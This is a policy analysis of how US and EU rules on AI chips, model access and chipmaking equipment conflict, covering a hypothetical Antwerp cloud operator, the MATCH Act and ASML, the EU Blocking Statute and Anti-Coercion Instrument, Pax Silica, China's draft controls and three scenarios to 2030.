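American AI labs are short of computing power. In March, Anthropic tightened its peak-hour usage limits for paying users, and by May it had agreed to pay its competitor xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent capacity. Shamir argues that if Anthropic ran much of its business in European data centres, an order shutting Europeans out would cost the company more, and Washington would be less likely to issue one.

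But Europe has little capacity to offer so far. The €30 billion planned for all seven gigafactories would pay for Anthropic's contract with xAI for a little over two years. Shamir's plan also competes with the French Council's for chips, because a chip that serves Anthropic's customers can't train a French model at the same time. European governments would have to decide how much capacity to use as leverage and how much to reserve for their own developers.

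Lithography seems a stronger source of leverage, since nobody else sells machines like ASML's, but it would be hard to use. The Dutch government would have to act, and doing so would harm its most important technology company. Withholding machines or spare parts from TSMC would also reduce the supply of chips that Europe itself buys, and the US could retaliate by holding back the light sources that ASML builds in San Diego. The threat might deter a long American embargo on Europe, but it probably would not deter a suspension of 18 days.

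Shamir cites Nvidia's sales to China as evidence that a large market can buy access. That evidence is weaker now, because Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 to China in November, less than a year after the US agreed to the sales. As an ally, Europe should be able to get better terms, but if US permission depends on a commercial deal, it can end when the deal does.

Countries might secure access more easily by working together. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, suggests pooling computing power with Britain, Canada, Australia and Singapore. Shamir would add Japan and South Korea, which are important to the chip supply chain, and proposes joint procurement on the model of the Eurofighter, a combat aircraft that four European countries developed together. Offending all of these countries at once could harm US interests. But they have few existing ways to coordinate,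 and each would be tempted to seek its own exemption, as Britain did in June.

Any bargain would have to include the US government. Anthropic could promise ENISA early access to each new model and notice before any interruption, but an American company must obey an export order whatever its contracts say. European governments would need Washington to commit to consulting them before issuing such an order, or to exempting agencies such as ENISA.

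## Where do US and EU rules pull a company in different directions?

A European company that uses American chips and models can usually obey both sets of rules by following the stricter one. So far, one side has rarely required what the other forbids. As of December 2026, the most serious dispute is over chipmaking machines. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would give the Netherlands 150 days to match American limits on ASML's business in China, after which the US would impose its own limits.

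### A cloud company in Antwerp

Suppose a Belgian-owned cloud company in Antwerp runs 2,000 H100s. In June 2026 it agreed to rent 1,000 of them for three years to a Stuttgart company owned by a Chinese carmaker. It also resells hosted access to an American frontier model. Its customers for that service are hospitals and engineering firms with staff from all over the world.

| What the company does | US rules | EU rules | Effect |
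|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the chips from a dealer in Frankfurt | No licence, because the buyer is Belgian-owned | No licence within the EU | Nothing to reconcile |
| Sells 200 used chips to Dubai | Re-export licence | Export licence from the Flemish authorities | The duties add up |
| Rents 1,000 chips to the Stuttgart company | Licence, because the parent is Chinese | No licence | A US duty only, but obeying it may break a contract |
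| Resells the American model | No general licence requirement | AI Act duties, mostly for the developer | Conflict possible if the US orders a nationality check |

The Flemish authorities and BIS may disagree about the buyer in Dubai. If either refuses a licence, the company loses the sale, but it never has to break one law to obey the other.

### A European customer with a Chinese parent

Under the EU treaties, a company formed in a member state and based in the EU has the same right to do business across the EU as a citizen of that state, regardless of who owns the company. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this principle in ruling against Hungary, which had stopped Xella, a Hungarian building-materials company, from buying a gravel quarry because the company had foreign owners. Xella's ownership chain ran through Bermuda. The EU makes exceptions, including in sanctions and its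 new investment-screening law, but its export-control list has no ownership test.

American officials would treat the Stuttgart company as Chinese. Its 1,000 H100s have a combined TPP of 15.8 million, above the limit of 12 million in section 744.24. The Antwerp company therefore has until 17 February 2027 to obtain a US licence. It could instead cut the rental to 750 chips, which have a combined TPP of about 11.9 million.

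EU rules don't normally require the company to rent out its chips, so it can comply with US law by stopping. But if it ends the contract before 2029, when it is due to expire, the customer can sue in a European court, and the judge doesn't have to treat American export law as binding. In 2016 the Court of Justice held that judges may still take such foreign rules into account as facts if the law governing the contract allows it. The result would depend heavily on whether the contract has a clause about export controls. Morrison Foerster advise data-centre operators to check their contracts for this kind of problem.

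The carmaker could also complain to Beijing. In June, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma (2026), told parliament in writing about a new Chinese decree against foreign laws that China considers unlawfully extraterritorial. The decree allows countermeasures, and China has announced a list of foreign organisations and individuals that help to carry out such laws. The Antwerp company might therefore face a real conflict between US and Chinese law, rather than between US and EU law.

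Section 744.24 has not yet forced a European operator to drop a customer in any public case. But a US ownership test has already caused trouble in Europe. In September 2025 BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to any business at least half owned by listed companies. This covered Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips whose Chinese parent, Wingtech, was on the list. US officials had told the Dutch government in June that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its Chinese chief executive to get an exemption.

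The Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia the day after the US ownership rule took effect. It cited poor management and denied acting under American pressure. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers ran short of parts. BIS suspended the ownership rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Unless BIS has extended the suspension, the rule again covers European subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies.

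### Sorting users by nationality

Anthropic responded to the June 2026 directive by switching both models off for everyone, so no European company had to sort its users by nationality and no clash with EU discrimination law arose. The Commission examined the practical consequences for European users, according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*. Even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the Antwerp company would have had few users left, because nearly all Belgians are foreign nationals under US law.

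A narrower order would cause more legal trouble in Europe. Suppose the Commerce Department allowed access only for citizens of its closest partners, Country Group A:5. A hospital in Antwerp could then let its French radiologists use the model, but not its Cypriot, Maltese or Iranian ones.

The EU treaties forbid discrimination between EU citizens on grounds of nationality, and since 2000 the Court of Justice has applied that ban to private employers as well as governments. Excluding the Cypriot radiologist would probably be unlawful. A 2018 regulation also restricts online sellers from treating customers in other member states differently because of their nationality or residence. It covers many cloud services and makes exceptions for requirements of EU or national law, but not for those of US law.

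The Iranian radiologist has less protection under EU law. The treaty ban does not generally cover citizens of non-EU countries, and the EU directive against racial discrimination excludes differences in treatment based on nationality. She could argue that the hospital was using nationality as a stand-in for ethnic origin. Her argument would be simpler in Belgium, where the anti-racism law lists nationality as a protected ground. But an employer can sometimes justify such a distinction, and a court might accept the loss of the whole service as a reason.

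The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also requires the hospital to have a legal basis for using its staff's nationality to control access to software. A legal obligation counts only if it comes from EU or member-state law. Consent is a weak basis because employees may not feel free to refuse their employer. The hospital would probably have to show that its legitimate interest in keeping the model outweighed the intrusion on its staff's privacy.

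The hospital would also have to collect as little information as possible. It could tell the Antwerp company which accounts were eligible without sending copies of passports. Greenberg Traurig advised companies in June to identify which foreign nationals could access the models and to record when access stopped. In Europe, records that name individual employees need a clear purpose and a time limit. If the Commerce Department demanded the names, the demand would be enforceable under the GDPR only if it rested on an international agreement, although there might be another legal ground for the transfer.

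American rules on arms exports have already caused a similar conflict in Canada. They restricted access by employees from certain countries, which brought employers into conflict with Canadian human-rights law. In 2008, Bell Helicopter settled a complaint in Quebec from a Haitian-born trainee it had turned away. In 2011, the State Department began letting foreign employers screen staff for substantial ties to embargoed countries instead of relying on nationality alone. A comparable exception would make a future order on AI models easier to follow in Europe, though the screening would involve a lot of personal data.

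### What the AI Office may ask to see

The Antwerp company only resells the model, so the AI Office would normally send its questions about the model's risks to the developer in California. If the AI Office asks for the results of hacking tests and for access to a version without safeguards, the developer can be fined for refusing.

Sending the material to Brussels could be an export under US law. The developer would not usually need a licence to send it to Belgium, but the Commerce Department could require one by letter. Classified information would be harder to share. If the NSA classified its own findings about the model, the developer's staff could not lawfully hand them over, even if the AI Office demanded them.

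Some of this conflict is avoidable, because the AI Office can test a model through its normal interface without taking a copy, and officials could read sensitive documents at the developer's premises. The AI Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets and national-security interests. But the June directive's ban on foreign users extended to the Commission's experts. The US withdrew the directive about a month before the Commission's power to demand access became enforceable. If the dates had overlapped, EU law could have required Anthropic to give the Commission access that the Commerce Department had forbidden.

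There is no public sign so far that the US has objected to the AI Office's requests for information. But the EU has had this kind of dispute with China. In 2024 the Commission raided the Polish and Dutch offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, in a subsidy investigation and asked for employees' emails stored in China. On 15 May 2026 China's justice ministry declared the investigation an improper use of extraterritorial jurisdiction, according to Conflict of Laws' *China’s Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU’s Extraterritorial Data Acquisition* (2026). The ministry acted under a regulation that had been in force for less than six weeks.

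China's complaint against the Commission resembles the Dutch complaint against the US. The EU can reply that Nuctech does business in Europe and that the investigation concerned its conduct there. American officials likewise justify regulating a Dutch machine by pointing to the American parts and technology used to make it. The EU objects more to this basis for regulation because it can apply to a sale between two companies outside the United States.

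### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would bring allied controls on chipmaking equipment into line with American ones. Members of both parties introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026, and there is a companion bill in the Senate. An early draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), told the administration to seek two changes from countries that make such equipment:

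- countrywide controls on certain machines, or other controls with the same practical effect
- a licence requirement for supplying or servicing equipment at certain chip factories, with a policy of refusing applications

If allies did not act within 150 days, the US bill would require the Commerce Department to apply American controls to their equipment (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). This would involve a wider foreign direct product rule, and the bill as introduced named five Chinese chip companies as restricted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reports that the sponsors later removed some restrictions after objections from allies and American technology companies, but kept a countrywide limit on ASML's immersion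 machines.

Servicing may matter more than new sales. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion. But without ASML's maintenance, Chinese factories would produce a growing share of faulty chips within 12 to 18 months. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, estimates that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14–15%. That would be almost €5 billion a year, based on its 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion.

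Supporters of the MATCH Act have a reasonable complaint about servicing. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials are barred from servicing restricted equipment in certain Chinese factories, while ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can still do so, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* The American companies lose business, but the factories keep some foreign support.

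The Dutch government objects to the bill's reach and its breadth. Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the restrictions went "too far", partly because they cover technology that cannot make AI chips, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026). Dassen argues that limiting sales would also make Chinese competitors develop their own tools faster. That is plausible over many years, but a servicing ban would affect factories much sooner, so his argument does little to answer the case for one.

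The MATCH Act also differs from EU law in how officials would treat export applications. In June, Sjoerdsma explained that under the EU Dual-Use Regulation, Dutch controls apply to all countries alike and officials judge each application on its merits. The MATCH Act would have them presume refusal for exports to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries of concern. Because the early draft accepts controls with "the same practical effect", the Netherlands could in theory keep its law and refuse nearly every application to export to China. But an exporter could then ask a Dutch court to decide whether officials had judged its application on its merits.

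If the Netherlands didn't comply and the US imposed its own controls, ASML would need both American and Dutch licences. As with the chips bound for Dubai, it could obey both governments by not shipping, so the objection is about who decides. The MATCH Act would repeat the pressure that preceded Dutch licensing of two older ASML models in 2024, but much more widely and with a deadline.

Dutch lobbying against the bill has grown into a European campaign. Sjoerdsma raised the bill with Commerce Secretary Lutnick and members of Congress in Washington in June, according to The Standard's *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*. At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands. Germany has its own interest because ASML's suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf are German. Trade commissioner Šefčovič said controls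 between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", as quoted in Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Two days later the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" and promised to raise it at the G20 summit in Miami (Reuters, cited in Chen (2026), *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’*).

The MATCH Act was not yet law on 8 December. Congress was considering it together with the annual defence bill, which it hoped to pass before the end of the year. But Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator who wants to keep restricting China's access to chip technology, said the MATCH Act was too broad and needed changes first. If the changes take too long, the bill could be delayed until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Sjoerdsma was due in Washington that week for two more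 days of talks.

### Could the EU forbid companies to comply?

The EU adopted the Blocking Statute in 1996 in response to American sanctions that reached European companies. It forbids people and companies in the EU from complying, directly or indirectly, with the foreign laws listed in its annex (Al-Haq, *Defending Justice*, 2025). It also bars European courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on those laws, and lets companies claim compensation for losses the laws cause.

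The annex mainly lists American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. It does not appear to include the EAR or the Export Control Reform Act, so the Statute doesn't stop the Antwerp company from obeying section 744.24. The Commission could use a delegated act to add an American export control, including the MATCH Act if it became law.

If the Commission listed section 744.24, the company would face the direct conflict it has so far avoided. It could no longer end the Stuttgart contract to comply with that section, but if it kept renting out the chips, BIS could cut off its next delivery. The Statute lets a company ask the Commission for permission to comply when refusing would cause serious damage, but a small cloud company would have to prove its case as the American deadline approached.

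Companies can also quietly obey the foreign law and give another reason for ending a contract. In 2021, after a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary cancelled an Iranian bank's phone contracts, the Court of Justice held that a company doesn't normally have to explain why it ends a contract. But if the evidence suggests it was complying with a foreign law listed in the Statute, it may have to prove that it wasn't. The court also told judges to consider whether keeping the contract would cause the company disproportionate losses. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human-rights organisation, wants the EU to use the Statute against US sanctions on the International Criminal Court, but acknowledges that the Statute's application has been limited and uneven.

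### Could the EU retaliate?

The Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, targets foreign governments, not European companies that obey them. It applies when a country uses or threatens measures affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a policy. The EU can respond with tariffs, limits on access to public contracts and restrictions on services or investment. As of January 2026, the EU had never used the instrument, according to Sidley's *The EU's "Trade Bazooka"* (2026).

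The definition fits some of the four disputes better than others. Section 744.24 is meant to limit Chinese companies' computing power, and the June directive is meant to keep two models from foreigners. The US did not use either one to demand a change in European policy. A threat of tariffs to make the Commission drop an AI Act investigation would fit much better. In November 2025 Lutnick linked lower steel tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules, and Schild (2025) argues in *US Coercion and EU Responses* that American pressure of this kind can meet the definition.

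Of the export measures, the MATCH Act fits the instrument best, because it would threaten restrictions unless the Netherlands changed its own. Washington could answer that it was protecting national security and that the restrictions would apply to products containing American technology. The EU would also have to decide whether a bill counts as a threat before Congress passes it. In October 2023, before the instrument had entered into force, the Dutch politician Laurens Dassen, of the pro-European party Volt, filed a motion to invoke it over American limits on ASML (IO+'s *ASML, The Netherlands or the EU*).

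The procedure is slow. The Commission has up to four months to examine a case, and the Council normally needs about two more to decide whether there is coercion. The EU must then try to negotiate before it retaliates. The MATCH Act's 150 days could run out before the Council votes.

That vote needs the support of at least 15 member states with 65% of the EU's population, though no single government can block it. The Netherlands and the five countries that backed it in November have about 45%, and it is easier for them to oppose a bill than to support a trade war over it. In *The Anti-Coercion Instrument*, the law firm Crowell & Moring expects member states to have difficulty agreeing on a response. According to Houthoff's *The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument*, any countermeasures must also be proportionate and avoid undue harm to the EU, and the Commission will consider how much Europe depends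 on the affected goods and services. Restrictions on American cloud services or AI models would hurt many of the European businesses they were meant to protect.

In June, Sjoerdsma refused to speculate about using any EU instrument against the MATCH Act, but by late November the minister was willing to discuss countermeasures. According to a Reuters report relayed in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), if the bill passes, the Dutch government will first ask Washington not to enforce it, then work with the EU to limit the damage, possibly by retaliating.

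## How could the two regimes move closer or further apart?

The United States and the EU promised to bring their technology policies closer together in a trade statement in August 2025, and again when the EU joined an American-led supply-chain group in June 2026. Neither promise is binding, and neither appears to have changed who needs a licence. The two systems will most likely remain separate until 2030, with officials settling disputes one at a time.

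### Forty billion dollars of chips

The European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), published on 21 August, sets out the trade deal that President Trump and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen struck in July. It mostly concerns trade barriers, but one paragraph links chips to security. The EU intends to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also plans to work with the US on "technology security requirements in line with those of the United States", to stop technology leaking to "destinations of concern". Once those requirements are in place, the US "will endeavour to facilitate" chip exports to the EU.

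This paragraph doesn't oblige anyone to buy or sell chips. Its energy purchases run to 2028, but its chip purchases have no deadline, and it isn't clear whose orders count. Even the €30 billion planned for seven gigafactories, which presumably also has to pay for buildings and power, would probably fall short of $40 billion. That total makes more sense if it includes private companies' orders.

Readers disagree about whether the same words are a threat or a guarantee. Export Compliance Daily's *US-EU Trade Framework Includes Export Control, Chip Purchase Commitments* (2025) took them to suggest that the US would withhold the chips until the EU tightened its security. But EU-owned companies could in practice already buy such chips without a licence, and a promise of later help does not threaten current sales.

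By contrast, the Commission joined the supply-chain group on the understanding that the 2025 statement guaranteed Europe's access to advanced chips, and planned to ask Washington to confirm this, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. The plan to seek confirmation suggests that the text contains no such guarantee. In any case, the framework is not legally binding, as the German Marshall Fund pointed out at the time.

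The tariff side of the deal has advanced furthest. The European Parliament approved it by 440 votes to 151, within days of the US order that cut Europeans off from Fable 5 (Stan, *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now*, 2026). The Council then adopted two regulations to carry out the tariff commitments (EUbusiness, *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal*, 2026).

Progress on the security requirements is harder to find. The EU moved closer to American practice when it added AI chips to its control list in November 2025, but the member states had made the underlying commitments in May, two months before Turnberry. To match the US, the EU would still have to control resales abroad, rentals of computing power and sales to Chinese-owned companies inside the Union. Controlling sales to those companies would conflict with the principle that a company formed in the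 EU counts as European whoever owns it.

Elsewhere in the statement, the two sides agreed to cooperate on export controls and investment reviews. The MATCH Act, under which the US would limit ASML's sales itself if the Dutch didn't, is hard to reconcile with that commitment.

### Testing a product once

Both sides also committed in 2025 to negotiate a mutual recognition agreement on cybersecurity, under which each would accept the other's test results. A company that sells a connected baby monitor in Boston and Brussels could then have an approved laboratory test it once for both markets.

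Talks don't appear to have begun by the summer of 2026. In May, DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a trade association for technology companies, called for work to start urgently. On 22 June, it was still asking the two governments to launch a programme (*A practical path to EU-US cybersecurity mutual recognition*, 2026).

The association wants to begin with radio equipment, because a 1998 agreement already lets approved American laboratories certify it for the EU market. But the broader Cyber Resilience Act replaces the EU's current cybersecurity requirements for such equipment on 11 December 2027, so a pilot that started now would have about a year. The EU's requirements are also compulsory, while the American Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary label for wireless consumer devices.

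An agreement would save manufacturers money, which is reason enough to want one. It would not help ENISA get the next version of Mythos, because it would cover product testing, not access to models. DIGITALEUROPE would leave model access to a revived EU–US Cyber Dialogue, where officials could agree on principles for giving defenders access.

### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica, the supply-chain group, in Washington on 12 December 2025. Its members want to secure everything AI hardware depends on, from minerals to data centres, and to rely less on China. Digital Policy Alert's *United States, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, Netherlands, United Kingdom, Israel* also names the United Arab Emirates and Australia among the countries behind the announcement.

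By May 2026, the members of Pax Silica also included Finland, Greece, India, Norway, the Philippines, Qatar and Sweden, according to Doolpa's *Norway Becomes 15th 'Pax Silica' Member* (2026). The Netherlands and Taiwan took part without signing, and the EU was an observer. The EU signed in late June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence* counts the EU and 23 countries, including Italy, as members.

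Before the member states let the Commission sign the declaration, France and others wanted a clear steering role for the Council, and some governments feared that the US would use the group to divide them. The Commission assured them that the declaration isn't legally binding and doesn't affect the EU's export controls or investment screening, according to Agence Europe.

Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) objects that the EU joined without a debate in the European Parliament or a published impact assessment. The objection is weaker because the declaration changes no law, but governments that meet regularly under American leadership may have policies nearly finished before parliaments see them.

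Joining Pax Silica has not exempted any country from US licensing. Singapore helped to launch the initiative, and eleven months later BIS imposed a licence requirement on AI chips going to Singapore. The United Arab Emirates has needed licences since 2023 and still needed them after it joined. These two cases suggest that an EU government can't rely on membership to secure its supply of chips.

### Proposals for going further

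The German Marshall Fund analysis proposes a transatlantic working group on frontier AI, where officials would resolve disputes over export controls before they caused friction. For the group to be useful, Washington would have to warn European officials before sending a letter like the one Anthropic received in June, which would sacrifice some of the speed and secrecy that make such letters attractive. The EU would probably have to hear American complaints about AI Act cases in the same group, although it regards those cases as law enforcement.

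The group would also need someone who could speak for both the Commission and the 27 governments that issue export licences. The analysis proposes basing the group on the cybersecurity agreement, which negotiators don't seem to have started on. A simpler first step would be to name an official on each side and require each side to phone the other before issuing an order.

According to the German Marshall Fund, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI made a more ambitious proposal over lunch with G7 leaders at the June 2026 summit in Evian, France. They urged the leaders to form a US-led coalition with binding rules for frontier AI. The coalition would arrange access to advanced models, keep adversaries out of the chip trade and cooperate on risks such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

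Binding rules would also limit the US government, whose current arrangements for testing models are voluntary. The EU would have to accept American leadership on rules it now writes itself. It would also have to aim its controls at particular countries, whereas Dutch officials stress that Dutch controls apply equally to all destinations. Congress and the European Parliament would probably both need to approve anything binding. The three companies have an interest in the design because they would supply the models the coalition shared, while their Chinese competitors stayed outside it. Governments could adopt the idea but write the rules without the companies.

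Guaranteed early access for allied cyber agencies is a narrower aim. Shamir argued in AI Frontiers that European leaders could have negotiated it before the June order. In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the European Commission promises a blueprint by the end of 2026 setting out which European organisations should qualify, how they must protect the models and how developers can tell them about new access programmes in advance. The blueprint is also meant to include an EU plan for cases where a company or a foreign government withdraws access.

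No developer has to follow this guidance, and a real guarantee would also require the US to promise in writing to exempt agencies such as ENISA from future orders. The US would lose some control over who learns of software flaws first. That loss would be serious, since Euronews (2026) reports that Mythos found exploitable weaknesses in highly sensitive US government systems within hours, according to American security agencies. In return, European agencies would have to accept strict vetting and limits on what they passed to their own governments. Those limits would be hard to maintain because 27 member states would want the results.

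Shared testing looks like the easiest form of cooperation to start. CAISI, the AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute could test new models together or accept one another's results. In its plan, the Commission points to an existing network for common testing methods, which the British institute coordinates. The Commission also admits that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU, and promises to support a European one in 2027.

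CAISI would have to reveal more of its methods, and the AI Office would have to rely on work it hadn't supervised. The main obstacle is that the AI Office can fine developers and the other two can't. A company may show CAISI an embarrassing weakness because CAISI can't punish it. But such a weakness may already be hard to keep secret from the AI Office, because signatories of the EU's Code of Practice have to give the Office any available reports from outside evaluators. If CAISI gives a developer an unclassified written report, the AI Office can presumably ask for it.

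### China's draft controls

China's draft export controls, published on 16 October 2026 as Announcement No. 48, also cover biomedicine and solar power. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) counts 14 technologies that China would ban from export and 26 that it would restrict. The commerce ministry calls the revision routine and denies that it targets any country.

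China would ban exports of the core technology of large AI models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents designed for settings such as national defence. Chan (2026) reports in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* that China could restrict models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters.

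A parameter count measures a model's size, whereas the EU's threshold measures the computation used to train it. A Chinese developer could keep a model to 1.9 trillion parameters and train it for longer. The outcome would then depend on the test for world-leading capabilities, which gives officials much more discretion.

Part of the system has been running since 16 October, when exporters had to start registering certain technology transfers, according to AsiaOne. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to an account affiliated with Chinese state television cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). China does not appear to have published a final version yet.

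Chinese controls might push the US and EU regimes closer together. If Beijing can refuse a licence for the next open-weight model, Europe's fallback from June becomes less secure, and European governments have more reason to seek firm terms from Washington.

But the same change gives Washington less reason to offer them, because a customer with fewer alternatives is easier to keep. European politicians could also conclude that both foreign suppliers are unreliable and spend more on European models. And the US doesn't need Europe's help to talk to China. Washington and Beijing set up a dialogue and an incident channel for advanced AI in September, while the German Marshall Fund is still asking for a transatlantic forum on AI export disputes.

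The effect is probably small so far. China would leave hosted access and most AI technology uncontrolled, and the quick registrations suggest that it wants its companies to keep selling abroad. If China refused licences for several leading models in a row, Europe would have to choose between making a closer deal with the US and investing much more at home. Current European policy favours investment.

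### Three paths to 2030

The paths below and their odds are judgements. There seem to be no published forecasts that assign them probabilities, but some authors have made predictions without numbers. The German Marshall Fund analysis predicts that conflicts like the one in June will recur unless the two sides create a forum for them. Shamir expected American oversight of models to stay reactive and political as long as there was no federal AI law.

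**Common licensing for trusted partners (about 10%).** By 2030 the US would treat European-owned companies like American ones when they buy chips for data centres in places such as Singapore. In return, the EU would control resales and rentals. Each side might accept the other's vetting of customers.

The EU is unlikely to adopt a test of who owns the buyer soon, because its legislation takes years. Its new investment-screening law will apply from January 2028, four years after the Commission proposed it. The Commission is still evaluating the export-control law, so a proposal in 2027 that took equally long would apply only in 2031. The Commission can add items to the common control list faster than that, but it can't use that power to create an ownership test. An earlier change would require legislators to move faster, either on their own initiative or in response to a serious incident.

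The two systems will most likely (about 65%) stay parallel, with disputes settled case by case, since this requires no new institution and lets every government keep its powers. BIS would keep writing worldwide rules, and the EU would keep objecting to some of them and copying others. Companies would follow the stricter rule. Disputes would end as the June one did, with a negotiated retreat that left the legal question open. This would suit large companies that can afford lawyers in both the US and the EU better than smaller ones, such as a cloud company in Antwerp.

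**Separate technology stacks (about 25%).** In this scenario, European governments would run most of their sensitive work on European or open-weight models, and at least one leading American model would be unavailable in the EU for a year or more. According to the German Marshall Fund analysis, full technological sovereignty is unachievable, but Europe will gradually move national-security data to home-grown systems. The analysis cites the June decision by France's domestic intelligence agency to replace the American company Palantir with the French company ChapsVision. German domestic intelligence has made a similar change. Separation in chips by 2030 is much less plausible because European models would still run mostly on American designs.

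Several events should show which way things are going:

| Event and date | Points to common licensing | Points to case-by-case settlement | Points to separate stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| European blueprint for access to cyber models, due by the end of 2026 | The US promises in writing to exempt allied agencies | Developers accept the criteria one by one | The EU has to use its plan for withdrawn access |
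| Final form of the November 2026 rule; comments close on 19 January 2027 | European-owned companies get the exemption that American ones have | BIS adjusts the threshold and little else | BIS adds an EU country to the listed destinations |
| US minimum standards for AI companies, due on 31 January 2027 | The AI Office accepts the same tests and documents | Companies keep two sets of paperwork | The standards stop companies from sharing test results with foreign governments |
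| First AI Act enforcement against an American model, possible since August 2026 | The AI Office and CAISI examine the model together | The company fixes the problem or pays a fine | The company leaves the EU, or Washington retaliates |
| EU export-control reform; no date yet for a proposal | The EU adds controls on resales and rentals | The common list gets longer, and licensing stays national | The EU forbids companies to obey some US export rules |

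A fine alone would be weak evidence that the two regimes are moving apart, since the EU has fined American technology companies for years without driving them out. A withdrawal order would be much stronger evidence, especially if the US responded with tariffs or a new licence requirement.

American politics could change any of these odds. A new president takes office in January 2029, and the government abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule less than four months after the last change of president. European companies signing ten-year data-centre contracts have to plan for at least one such reversal.
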